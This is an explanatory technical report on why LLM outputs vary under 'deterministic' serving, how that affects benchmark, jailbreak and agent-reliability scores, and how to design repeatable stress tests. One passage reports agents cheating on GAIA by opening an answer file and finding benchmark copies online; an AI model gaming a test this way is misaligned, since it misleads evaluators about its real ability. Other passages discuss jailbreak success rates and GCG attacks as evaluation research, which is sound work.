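The order of additions depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a two-core GPU that must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With only one request, the cores split the sum and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each core takes whole requests and calculates ((a + b) + c) + d. Both methods are correct and efficient, but they can round differently.

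The same prompt can get different replies depending on how many other requests the server is handling, which varies with demand. The server would return the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user controls only one of those requests. This variation also occurs on servers without GPUs.

### Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention

The remedy is to make every kernel (a small program that performs one operation) batch-invariant, so that it gives the same result for a request whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had to change only the three operations that add up many numbers.

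Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, using the average of their squares. Usually one core handles a whole list. When there are fewer lists than cores, a fast kernel splits each list between several cores, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant version never splits a list, even if some cores are idle. The slowdown is small because small batches finish quickly.

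In matrix multiplication, each output number is a sum of products. A kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each core a tile. For small batches, it may instead split each sum between cores, or switch to a GPU instruction that works on smaller tiles and adds in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch. It runs about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for this operation.

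Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because it combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text, and the server keeps some of that information in a cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. It needs five blocks if it handles the two groups separately (three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones) but only four if it handles all 128 together, and the order of addition differs. The batch-invariant version puts the new tokens into the cache before computing attention, so the layout is always the same.

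For long texts, an attention kernel also has to split the sum between cores. An ordinary kernel uses as many parts as it takes to keep the GPU busy, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 in one batch and two parts of 500 in another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

### One prompt, a thousand replies

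To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

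The speed test used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens. Generating them took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than with the ordinary kernels.

Later measurements showed larger slowdowns. Zhao and colleagues report that batch-invariant kernels reduce a server's throughput by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a deterministic reply. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

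Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch size instead. It processes each prompt separately, then generates the replies in a batch of constant size, filling any empty places with dummy entries. At a given batch size, most ordinary kernels treat every position alike, so a request's result doesn't depend on its position. In one test with 32 requests, generating the next token for each took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun.

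Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have documented deterministic modes, which *MarginGate* (2026) cites. Both still run noticeably slower in these modes, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). Deterministic serving also doesn't guarantee that another laboratory will get the same text. CoRun's guarantee, for example, does not cover changes in GPU type, kernel version, number format or how the model is divided between GPUs.

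### How a rounding error becomes a different reply

Most rounding errors have no visible effect, because the most probable token is usually far ahead of the next. A reply changes when two tokens nearly tie. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example from two runs that had produced the same text up to this point:

| Next token | Probability in one run | Probability in the other |
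|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The model used BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. In the run that chose "know", the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between their logits. Between 16 and 32, consecutive BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could have decided the choice.

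Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. Long replies have more chances to diverge. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, independently of the others, a 100-token reply would change about 10% of the time and a 10,000-token reply almost always. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, are particularly prone to diverging. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most probable next tokens in these models often had very similar probabilities.

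Changing one word often leaves the meaning of a reply unchanged, but when a harmful request is near the model's decision boundary, one of the two competing tokens may begin a refusal and the other a harmful answer. If rounding can shift the gap between their logits by 0.125, it can change the outcome when the refusal token leads by 0.1, but not when it leads by 3.

Stress tests seek out prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance. An attack that revises a prompt until the model first complies may stop just past that boundary, where a slightly different calculation can make the model refuse again. The results of a stress test are therefore likely to vary more between runs than those of an ordinary test of the same size on the same model, and randomness in the judge's verdicts adds to the variation.

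### Effects on test scores

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports an early systematic measurement of how much a model's outputs vary on the same input. Five models each completed eight multiple-choice tasks ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs.

The paper also reports a much larger figure, a gap of about 70 points between the best and worst possible accuracy. The best possible accuracy counts questions answered correctly in any of ten runs, and the worst counts only those answered correctly in all ten, so the gap is not between two actual runs. On 100 college mathematics questions, Mixtral-8x7B answered 75% correctly at least once and only 3% correctly every time. Its median accuracy was 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the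 four options, so it was probably guessing on many questions.

Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause because they accessed the models through hosted services. One of their results fits the later explanation well. The hosted Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 22% of the college mathematics questions, while a local copy without the usual speed optimisations was deterministic.

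Yuan and colleagues controlled the hardware themselves, testing each model at temperature zero in 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated the test in three number formats. BF16 keeps 7 bits after the leading digit, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points.

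| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract describes a standard deviation of 9.15 points as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the range. With 12 results, a standard deviation that large means the best and worst differ by at least 17.5 points. AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the gap was at least six problems, or 20 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only about one point. More than 90% of its BF16 replies to those problems differed between setups, so most of the changes in wording must have left the score unaffected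 or cancelled each other out.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes this paper as an example of an explanation it rejects, that outputs differ because the order of parallel threads varies. The paper's measurements stand under either explanation, since a change in batch size or hardware can alter the order of addition without any randomness in the threads.

FP32 needs about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged. Even at higher precision, a token can occasionally change. Batch-invariant kernels prevent changes caused by batch size but not those caused by new hardware. A tester who can't use either method can sample replies at random and average many runs. For the DeepSeek model on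 AIME in BF16, increasing the number of runs from 16 to 64 reduced the standard deviation between setups from 1.72 points to 0.37.

The choice of serving program can affect results even without batching. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on the same GPU, one request at a time, with five serving programs and a reference program. On a set of school mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. Excluding Ollama reduces the gap from 16.6 points to 4.9. Some of the differences came from default settings that a tester can correct, and the rest from rounding.

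Despite these differences, the models ranked in the same order as with the reference program in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was a test of 198 science questions, where the DeepSeek model came out one question ahead of Qwen3 4B when run with one of the programs.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) attributes about 39% of the variance between serving programs to the programs themselves. The other 61% came from random sampling and differing default settings, which a tester can largely control. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even within one program, changing only the attention kernel altered the text of 39% to 55% of replies.

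There is less evidence on attack success rates. Pape and colleagues found that the success rate of jailbreaks on the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on which program served the model. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found differences of only 1 to 3 points between some open models run locally and the same models run on a hosting service. A nine-point difference could hide the benefit of a modest defence, but it could not make a strong one look useless.

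### Changes to hosted models

Even with better kernels, a test isn't repeatable if the company that hosts the model changes it. Chao and colleagues published the exact prompts from a GCG attack, which had succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% of those to GPT-4. When they tested the same prompts again on 5 June 2024, the success rate on the GPT models had fallen to about 5%. They think OpenAI had probably patched the models. The fall must have been almost entirely in GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 was already at 4%.

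A second team that ran the published attack that June would have concluded that the original figure was wrong. Naming the model version may not be enough to prevent this, because JailbreakBench already specifies a dated one, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106. Its leaderboard also records the date of each evaluation and whether the model was local or hosted. These records can show that two results may describe different systems, but they don't make the earlier system available again. If the company withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the test.

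A hosted model's output also depends on more than its weights. The company can add a hidden system prompt, filter requests and replies, or send some requests to different hardware, and outside testers may not know when any of these change. There are also settings users cannot change, such as the temperature in GPT-5. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes this limit, and reports a success rate close to 96% each of the three times it ran the same task with GPT-5, so the lack of control did little harm there.

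Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two hosted Claude models ten times each at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their test can't show why the models differed. Batch size, hardware and hidden software could all contribute, and only the company hosting the models could separate their effects.

### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

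A deterministic model gives the same output each time it receives exactly the same input, whether that output is right or wrong. Adding a space or replacing a word changes the calculation, so a model that refuses a harmful request on every run may comply with a slightly different version.

A deterministic test can also miss failures that users will encounter. Suppose that, under ordinary serving, a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt in eight runs out of 1,000, as often as "New York City" appeared in the Feynman experiment. A deterministic server will give the same reply every time. That reply will probably be harmless, in which case repeating the test would never reveal the problem. A hundred runs under ordinary serving would have about a 55% chance of revealing it, if the runs were independent.

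## Consistency under rewording, faults and repeated runs (2023 onwards)

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a booking system. It can fail a task that it completed earlier, even if nobody is attacking it. The user may have worded the request differently, a tool may have timed out, or the model may have taken different steps. Researchers test for these causes separately by rewording the instructions, injecting faults into the tools and repeating the task unchanged.

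Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and punctuation, could change the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points. That was an extreme case, and the model is now old. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, presented at the ICML conference, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. On one set of tasks, one agent lost about a third of its successes when the researchers reworded the instructions, while another lost none. They also studied faults and repeated runs.

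### Succeeding once or every time

In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and makes changes such as rebooking a flight. It succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should.

To measure consistency, τ-bench uses pass^k, its name for the all-of-k rate (success in every one of k runs). The similar-looking pass@k is the any-of-k rate (success in at least one). A tester who has run a task n times can estimate both by counting groups of k runs:

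pass^k = (groups with only successes) / (all groups of k runs)

pass@k = 1 − (groups with only failures) / (all groups of k runs)

If an agent succeeds in four out of five runs of a task, there are ten ways to pick three of the five runs. Four of the ten groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%. The tester then averages each rate over all tasks.

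### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. These are consistency between repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm it does when it breaks a rule).

The main measure of consistency is outcome consistency. For T tasks, where p₁ to p_T are the shares of successful runs on each task,

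outcome consistency = (1/T) × [(2p₁ − 1)² + (2p₂ − 1)² + … + (2p_T − 1)²]

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. With four successes in five runs, the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. With three successes, it is 0.04. Repeated failure counts as consistent because a user can plan around tasks that an agent always fails.

Five runs can't split evenly, so no task can score 0. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will have unanimous results in 2 of the 32 possible sequences of five runs, a four-to-one split in 10 and a three-to-two split in 20. Its average score is therefore

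(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2

With three runs, the same agent would average 0.33, so two teams that use different numbers of runs will report different consistency scores for the same agent. If C is the score that unlimited independent runs would give, k runs give C + (1 − C)/k on average. A score of 0.60 from five runs therefore corresponds to a C of about 0.50.

Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score. Another third measures whether the agent takes the same steps in each run. If it searches, reads and calculates in one run, but reads, searches and calculates in the next, the mix of actions scores 1 because it is identical, while the order scores only 0.33 because two of the three positions differ. The last third measures how consistently the agent uses money, time and other resources across runs.

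### Measuring robustness, predictability and safety

All three robustness scores use the same formula:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, 1)

The changed conditions are faults in the tools, a different format for the tools and their data, or reworded instructions. If accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, the score is 0.8. If it rises to 55%, the score is 1, because the formula caps it at 1.

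Ignoring improvements also lowers the average score below 1 for an agent that the change does not affect. By chance, such an agent will do slightly better about half the time and slightly worse the other half, and the formula counts only the losses.

Because robustness is the ratio of accuracy after rewording to accuracy before it, a model can lose more percentage points than another and still score better. On general assistant tasks, rewording lowered the accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku, an early Anthropic model, from 12.9% to about 8.5%, a robustness of 0.66. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell by more points, from 62.8% to about 57%, but its robustness was 0.91.

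After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Its predictability score is one minus the average squared difference between that confidence, as a fraction, and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, however often it succeeds. In the final results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, nine of the 15 agents average below 0.75 across both benchmarks.

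For safety, a language model reads the record of each run and lists the rules that the agent broke:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. An agent could therefore rank high for reliability and still make unauthorised refunds.

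### Running the study

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent attempted two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculations or reading files, and a program checks each answer against the correct one. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. An agent that solves a task correctly but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key will look overconfident. Predictability improved for almost every agent when the faulty tasks were removed.

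The protocol was:

- Run each task five times with nothing changed.
- Have GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Select 20% of the calls to tools for an injected fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Change the format of the tools and data, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM.

They set the temperature to zero where they could, so that the remaining variation would come from causes such as server load. The reasoning models did not allow this and ran at their providers' defaults, so random sampling may explain some of their variation.

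### Large gains in accuracy, smaller gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of development improved reliability only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The table shows GAIA results from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for three agents. Claude 3 Haiku was released in March 2024, GPT-5.2 (here without its reasoning mode) in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

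| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy nearly doubled, while outcome consistency rose by only 0.02. Most of the gain in overall reliability came from robustness.

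Whether the improvement in reliability is small depends on the scale. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rose 54 points, from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 71.1% for GPT-5.5, while reliability rose 15 points, from 0.69 to 0.84. The gap is narrower when the gains are measured as reductions in the shortfall from a perfect score. The error rate fell by 65% and unreliability (one minus reliability) by 48%.

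The second scale is close to how the researchers think about future progress. In *New Paper*, a post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They don't believe a straight-line projection, which they calculate would give perfect reliability in three years.

### Why a weak model can look consistent

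Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. The formula could also explain this, because the results of an agent that almost never succeeds can't vary much.

If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², and it equals that minimum when the agent succeeds equally often on every task. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has an outcome consistency of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.55, while GPT-5.5 has 0.60 and a minimum of 0.07. Claude 3 Haiku's score is therefore 64% of the way from its minimum to 1, and GPT-5.5's is 57%, a much smaller gap than the one between their raw scores.

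The paper's description of its measures as independent of accuracy is therefore too strong for outcome consistency, and it is also too strong for predictability. An agent with 79.5% accuracy that reported 79.5% confidence on every task would score 0.837 for predictability, even though its confidence would not distinguish the tasks it failed from those it passed. GPT-5.5 has that accuracy on τ-bench and scores 0.844.

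### Three runs of 26 tasks

The dashboard has a page for each agent, such as Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The figures on these three pages do not fit the five runs per task that the paper describes. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs, which is 26 tasks run three times. Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The other two agents' accuracies also match 78 runs and not 130.

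A task run three times scores 1 if all the results agree and 0.11 if they don't, so the published averages determine how many tasks had unanimous results. Together with each agent's accuracy, that number puts bounds on how many tasks the agent completed in all three runs and how many it completed at least once.

| τ-bench, 26 tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
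| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with the same result in all three runs | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Tasks completed in all three runs | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks completed at least once | 8 to 10 | 18 or 19 | 23 or 24 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |

GPT-5.5 solved about 90% of tasks in at least one of three runs (pass@3) and about 70% in all three (pass^3), so its success on roughly one task in five varied between runs. This supports the finding that an agent able to solve a task often does not solve it consistently.

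The table is weaker evidence for trends in consistency. The three agents span two years but differ by one task each. With so few tasks, the true improvement could be zero or several times larger than measured. GPT-5.2's prompt robustness of 0.872 corresponds to a drop in accuracy of less than eight percentage points, or about two tasks. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score means little because the model solved few tasks to begin with.

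### How hard the fault test was

On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents had a fault robustness of at least 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as a ceiling effect and caution that their tests cover only some of the problems agents face in practice. The way they injected faults also made the test milder than one would expect from the 20% fault rate.

The code printed in the paper works as follows for each call to a tool:

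1. With a probability of 20%, choose a fault. Otherwise, make the call normally.
2. Try to recover up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If an attempt succeeds, make the call normally.
3. If all three attempts fail, pass the fault to the agent.

The probability that an agent encounters a fault on any one call is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%. An agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of encountering at least one fault, compared with 89% if every chosen fault had reached it. The text attributes the retries to the agent, but the printed code runs them before the agent receives anything, so a high score may be due more to the test program than to the agent.

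Most of the faults were also easy to recognise, because 90% were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, all of which show an agent that the call failed. The other 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. An agent might take an empty response to mean that no flights are available, but such responses reached it in only about 0.2% of calls.

GPT-5.2 was the exception on GAIA. Its accuracy fell from 33.2% to about 21% when faults were introduced, a fault robustness of 0.62. It lost nothing to faults on τ-bench. The loss on GAIA is surprisingly large for so few visible faults, and something else may have changed between the two sets of runs.

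### Rewording that changes the task

Prompt robustness separated the agents more clearly, ranging from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline booking system allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On the open web, an agent that misreads a question may follow a different line of search.

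The comparison assumes that rewording a question keeps its meaning, but one of the paper's examples changes it. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, which makes the question easier by giving away two steps of the reasoning. It also asks for "recent" census data instead of the most recent, which makes it less precise.

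The researchers removed leftover formatting and any version under ten characters, but those filters would not catch such changes. If some versions are easier and others harder, their effects partly cancel, and the limit of 1 hides any overall gain. A person would have to compare the versions to show how much of a low score comes from the agent and how much from GPT-4o's rewriting.

The environment test overlaps with the wording test. On GAIA, the environment test changed the tools and also the question, for example by removing capital letters, rewriting a date and adding "please" and "thank you". A low environment score on GAIA could therefore reflect sensitivity to wording.

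### An error in the first version

The first preprint calculated outcome consistency incorrectly. It divided the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at the task's own success rate, and subtracted the result from one. For four successes in five runs, the sample variance is 0.20 and the largest possible variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The formula gives 1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25, which the program raised to zero. Every other task with mixed results also scored zero, so the overall score was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

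Four readers independently noticed the mistake. On its dashboard, Princeton attributes it to using the sample variance, which for k runs is k/(k − 1) times the observed variance. Switching to the observed variance would not have been enough, because in this example that variance is 0.16, the same as the number it is divided by, so 1 − 0.16/0.16 is still zero. The essential correction was to divide by 0.25, the largest variance at any success rate, which gives 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36.

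Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% under the old formula. In the final version, the GAIA scores range from 0.58 to 0.84. The change in formula explains part of this rise, but the final version also added newer models and changed the program that runs the agents.

Some of those program changes were necessary because agents could cheat on GAIA. The answers were in a file that the agent could open, and some agents found copies of the benchmark online. Princeton removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host them. It also added a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. A fault like this lowers accuracy but can raise outcome consistency, because the agent fails in every run.

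### One agent program and one safety judge

The program around a model, often called a scaffold, gives it access to tools and determines what happens after an error. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark, so their results describe each model in a particular scaffold. They acknowledge that another scaffold could produce different results. For instance, one that checks each booking before confirming it might make the same model more consistent.

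The safety scores depend on GPT-4o as the judge. It flagged violations in 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's 78 τ-bench runs (64%) and five of GPT-5.5's 78 (6.4%). The difference is too large for chance, though the judge may have made systematic mistakes. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Severity is less certain. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate, but GPT-5.5's five violations had an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where medium counts as 0.5 and high as 1. The conversion from the judge's ratings to this scale is also lenient, because it counts ratings of 6 to 8 out of 10 as medium, although the judge's instructions define them as high.

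### Whether capability is enough

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. One may always fail the same tasks, which a developer can investigate or withhold from it, while the other fails different tasks each time. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with perfect accuracy, which would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. They reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy and that researchers keep designing harder tasks.

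The objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises, because the minimum possible outcome consistency rises too. At 63% accuracy, the minimum is 0.07, so accuracy places almost no limit on how inconsistent an agent can be. At 90% it is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. High accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency well before accuracy reaches 100%, but the agents in this study had not reached that range, and their highest accuracy on GAIA was 79.2%.

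A high consistency score may still not be enough for unattended work. An agent with 99% accuracy handling 1,000 requests a day makes about ten mistakes a day, and nobody knows in advance which requests to check. Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, but acknowledge that they could be wrong.

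A second objection is that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can leave out or reweight the parts of the score that do not suit their purpose. This is reasonable, but it makes the overall score less useful for comparing agents across different jobs.

Engineers also define reliability more narrowly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count an agent as reliable if it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and asks a person for help. GAIA gives credit only for correct answers, so asking for help earns none. Rabanser and colleagues call their measures a working version of reliability because researchers have not agreed on what counts as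 a failure or which conditions an agent should face.

The study excludes deliberate attacks, so its scores do not measure resistance to them. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks with the original instructions, and on four of the five reworded versions of every task. Its average accuracy on the reworded versions is also 80%, so its prompt robustness is 1, but an attacker who can choose the wording could make it fail every task.

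## Designing a stress test that others can repeat

Another team can repeat a stress test only if the first team publishes enough detail to rebuild it and states how much two valid results may differ. Suppose an airline wants to know whether its customer-service model still resolves requests when customers word them differently. The testers write 200 tasks with known correct outcomes, such as refunding a particular ticket, and reword each one in five ways. They run each rewording five times, for a total of 5,000 runs.

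### The claim and the pass mark

Before running the test, the testers write down the claim, for example that rewording lowers the success rate by no more than ten percentage points. They also decide how to interpret the result. In this example, the model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the drop in success rate is below ten points, and fails if the whole interval is above ten points. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

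Testers need to define a failure just as carefully. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable actions as well as wrong outcomes, so a model that refunds the right ticket but opens another customer's records in the process has failed. A false statement about the rules should also count as a failure. Air Canada ended up in a legal dispute after its chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

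Testers who make these choices after seeing the results can change the conclusion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of research that uses language models to label data. Varying the model and the prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses. Someone who deliberately chose these settings could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

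### Rewordings that keep the right answer

"Can I move my flight to Friday without paying a fee?" can become "can i switch to friday for free", but not "Can I move my flight to Friday?", because the right answer may then be different. Two people therefore read all 1,000 rewordings next to the originals and replace any that either of them rejects. At 30 seconds each, this takes each reader a little over eight hours. They do it before anyone runs the model on the rewordings, so its answers can't influence which ones they keep.

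The check guards against what happened in Rabanser and colleagues' agent study, where GPT-4o made a question easier while rewording it. Messing adds that the answer format and scoring method must also stay the same, or the test will mix their effects with the effect of the wording.

### Budget, settings and baseline

Next, the testers fix the budget at 20 calls to the booking system per run, with no second attempt after a bad reply. A later team that allowed 40 calls would be running an easier test. The testers also record the settings, because small differences in setup changed the attack success rates that Beyer and colleagues measured.

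| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | A checksum of the weights (a short code that changes if the file does), or a hosted model's dated version and the dates of the runs |
| Prompt | The full system prompt and chat template |
| Precision | The number format, such as BF16 or 8-bit |
| Decoding | Temperature, other sampling settings and the maximum reply length |
| Seeds | One for each run, or the formula that generates them |
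| Hardware and software | GPU type and number, batch size, and the serving program's version |
| Judge | Its version, instructions, temperature and score threshold |

The test should use the temperature that customers will get. Lowering it to zero makes runs agree with one another, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that this can make the score less precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1 and the variance triples to 1/4. A single run per question at the normal temperature has the same total variance, 1/4. Averaging repeated runs can bring that down towards 1/12, but it has no effect at temperature zero, where every run gives the same answers.

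The baseline is the original wording of each task, run five times with the same settings, which adds 1,000 runs. The testers mix these runs in with the others because a hosted model might change from one week to the next. They also run a few tasks with the booking system switched off. If the scoring program still records refunds, it is faulty. Similarly, an image attack that fails with no limit on its changes must be faulty.

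Suppose the success rate is 64% with the original wordings and 60% with the new ones.

### Checking the judge

A program can check whether the refund is in the database, but a person or a language model has to judge whether a reply misstates the rules. If the testers use a language model, they randomly pick 50 runs that it passed and 50 that it failed. People then label these 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts.

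Suppose people agree with 48 of the 50 passes and 45 of the 50 failures. The judge passed 60% of the reworded runs, so the corrected success rate is

0.60 × 48/50 + 0.40 × 5/50 = 0.616

The correction is small, but it is uncertain because it rests on only 100 labels. It adds a standard error of about 2.4 points, which more tasks would not reduce. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly finds that when a language model is used as a judge to compare systems, one part of the error stays the same however many items the test contains.

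An LLM judge that repeats its scores may still be wrong. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 replies twice and never changed a score. Its reliability coefficient was a perfect 1.000, and would have been the same however bad the scores were. A stricter check is to reword the judge's instructions and see which scores change.

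### How precise the result is

Apart from the judge's errors, the 60% success rate varies by chance for three reasons. Tasks differ in difficulty, some wordings of a task are harder than others, and the model may succeed on one run of a wording and fail on the next. Suppose we estimate from a pilot that the variance is 0.15 between tasks, 0.04 between wordings of the same task and 0.05 between runs of the same wording. The total is 0.24, which is the variance of a yes-or-no result with a 60% success rate (0.6 × 0.4).

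Averaging divides each variance by the number of separate draws, here 200 tasks, 1,000 wordings and 5,000 runs:

standard error = √(0.15/200 + 0.04/1000 + 0.05/5000) = √0.0008 ≈ 0.028

The standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either way (1.96 standard errors). Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the tasks. The table shows how much uncertainty other designs would give.

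| Tasks | Wordings per task | Runs per wording | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 5.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 50 | 50,000 | 5.5 points |
| 200 | 50 | 5 | 50,000 | 5.4 points |
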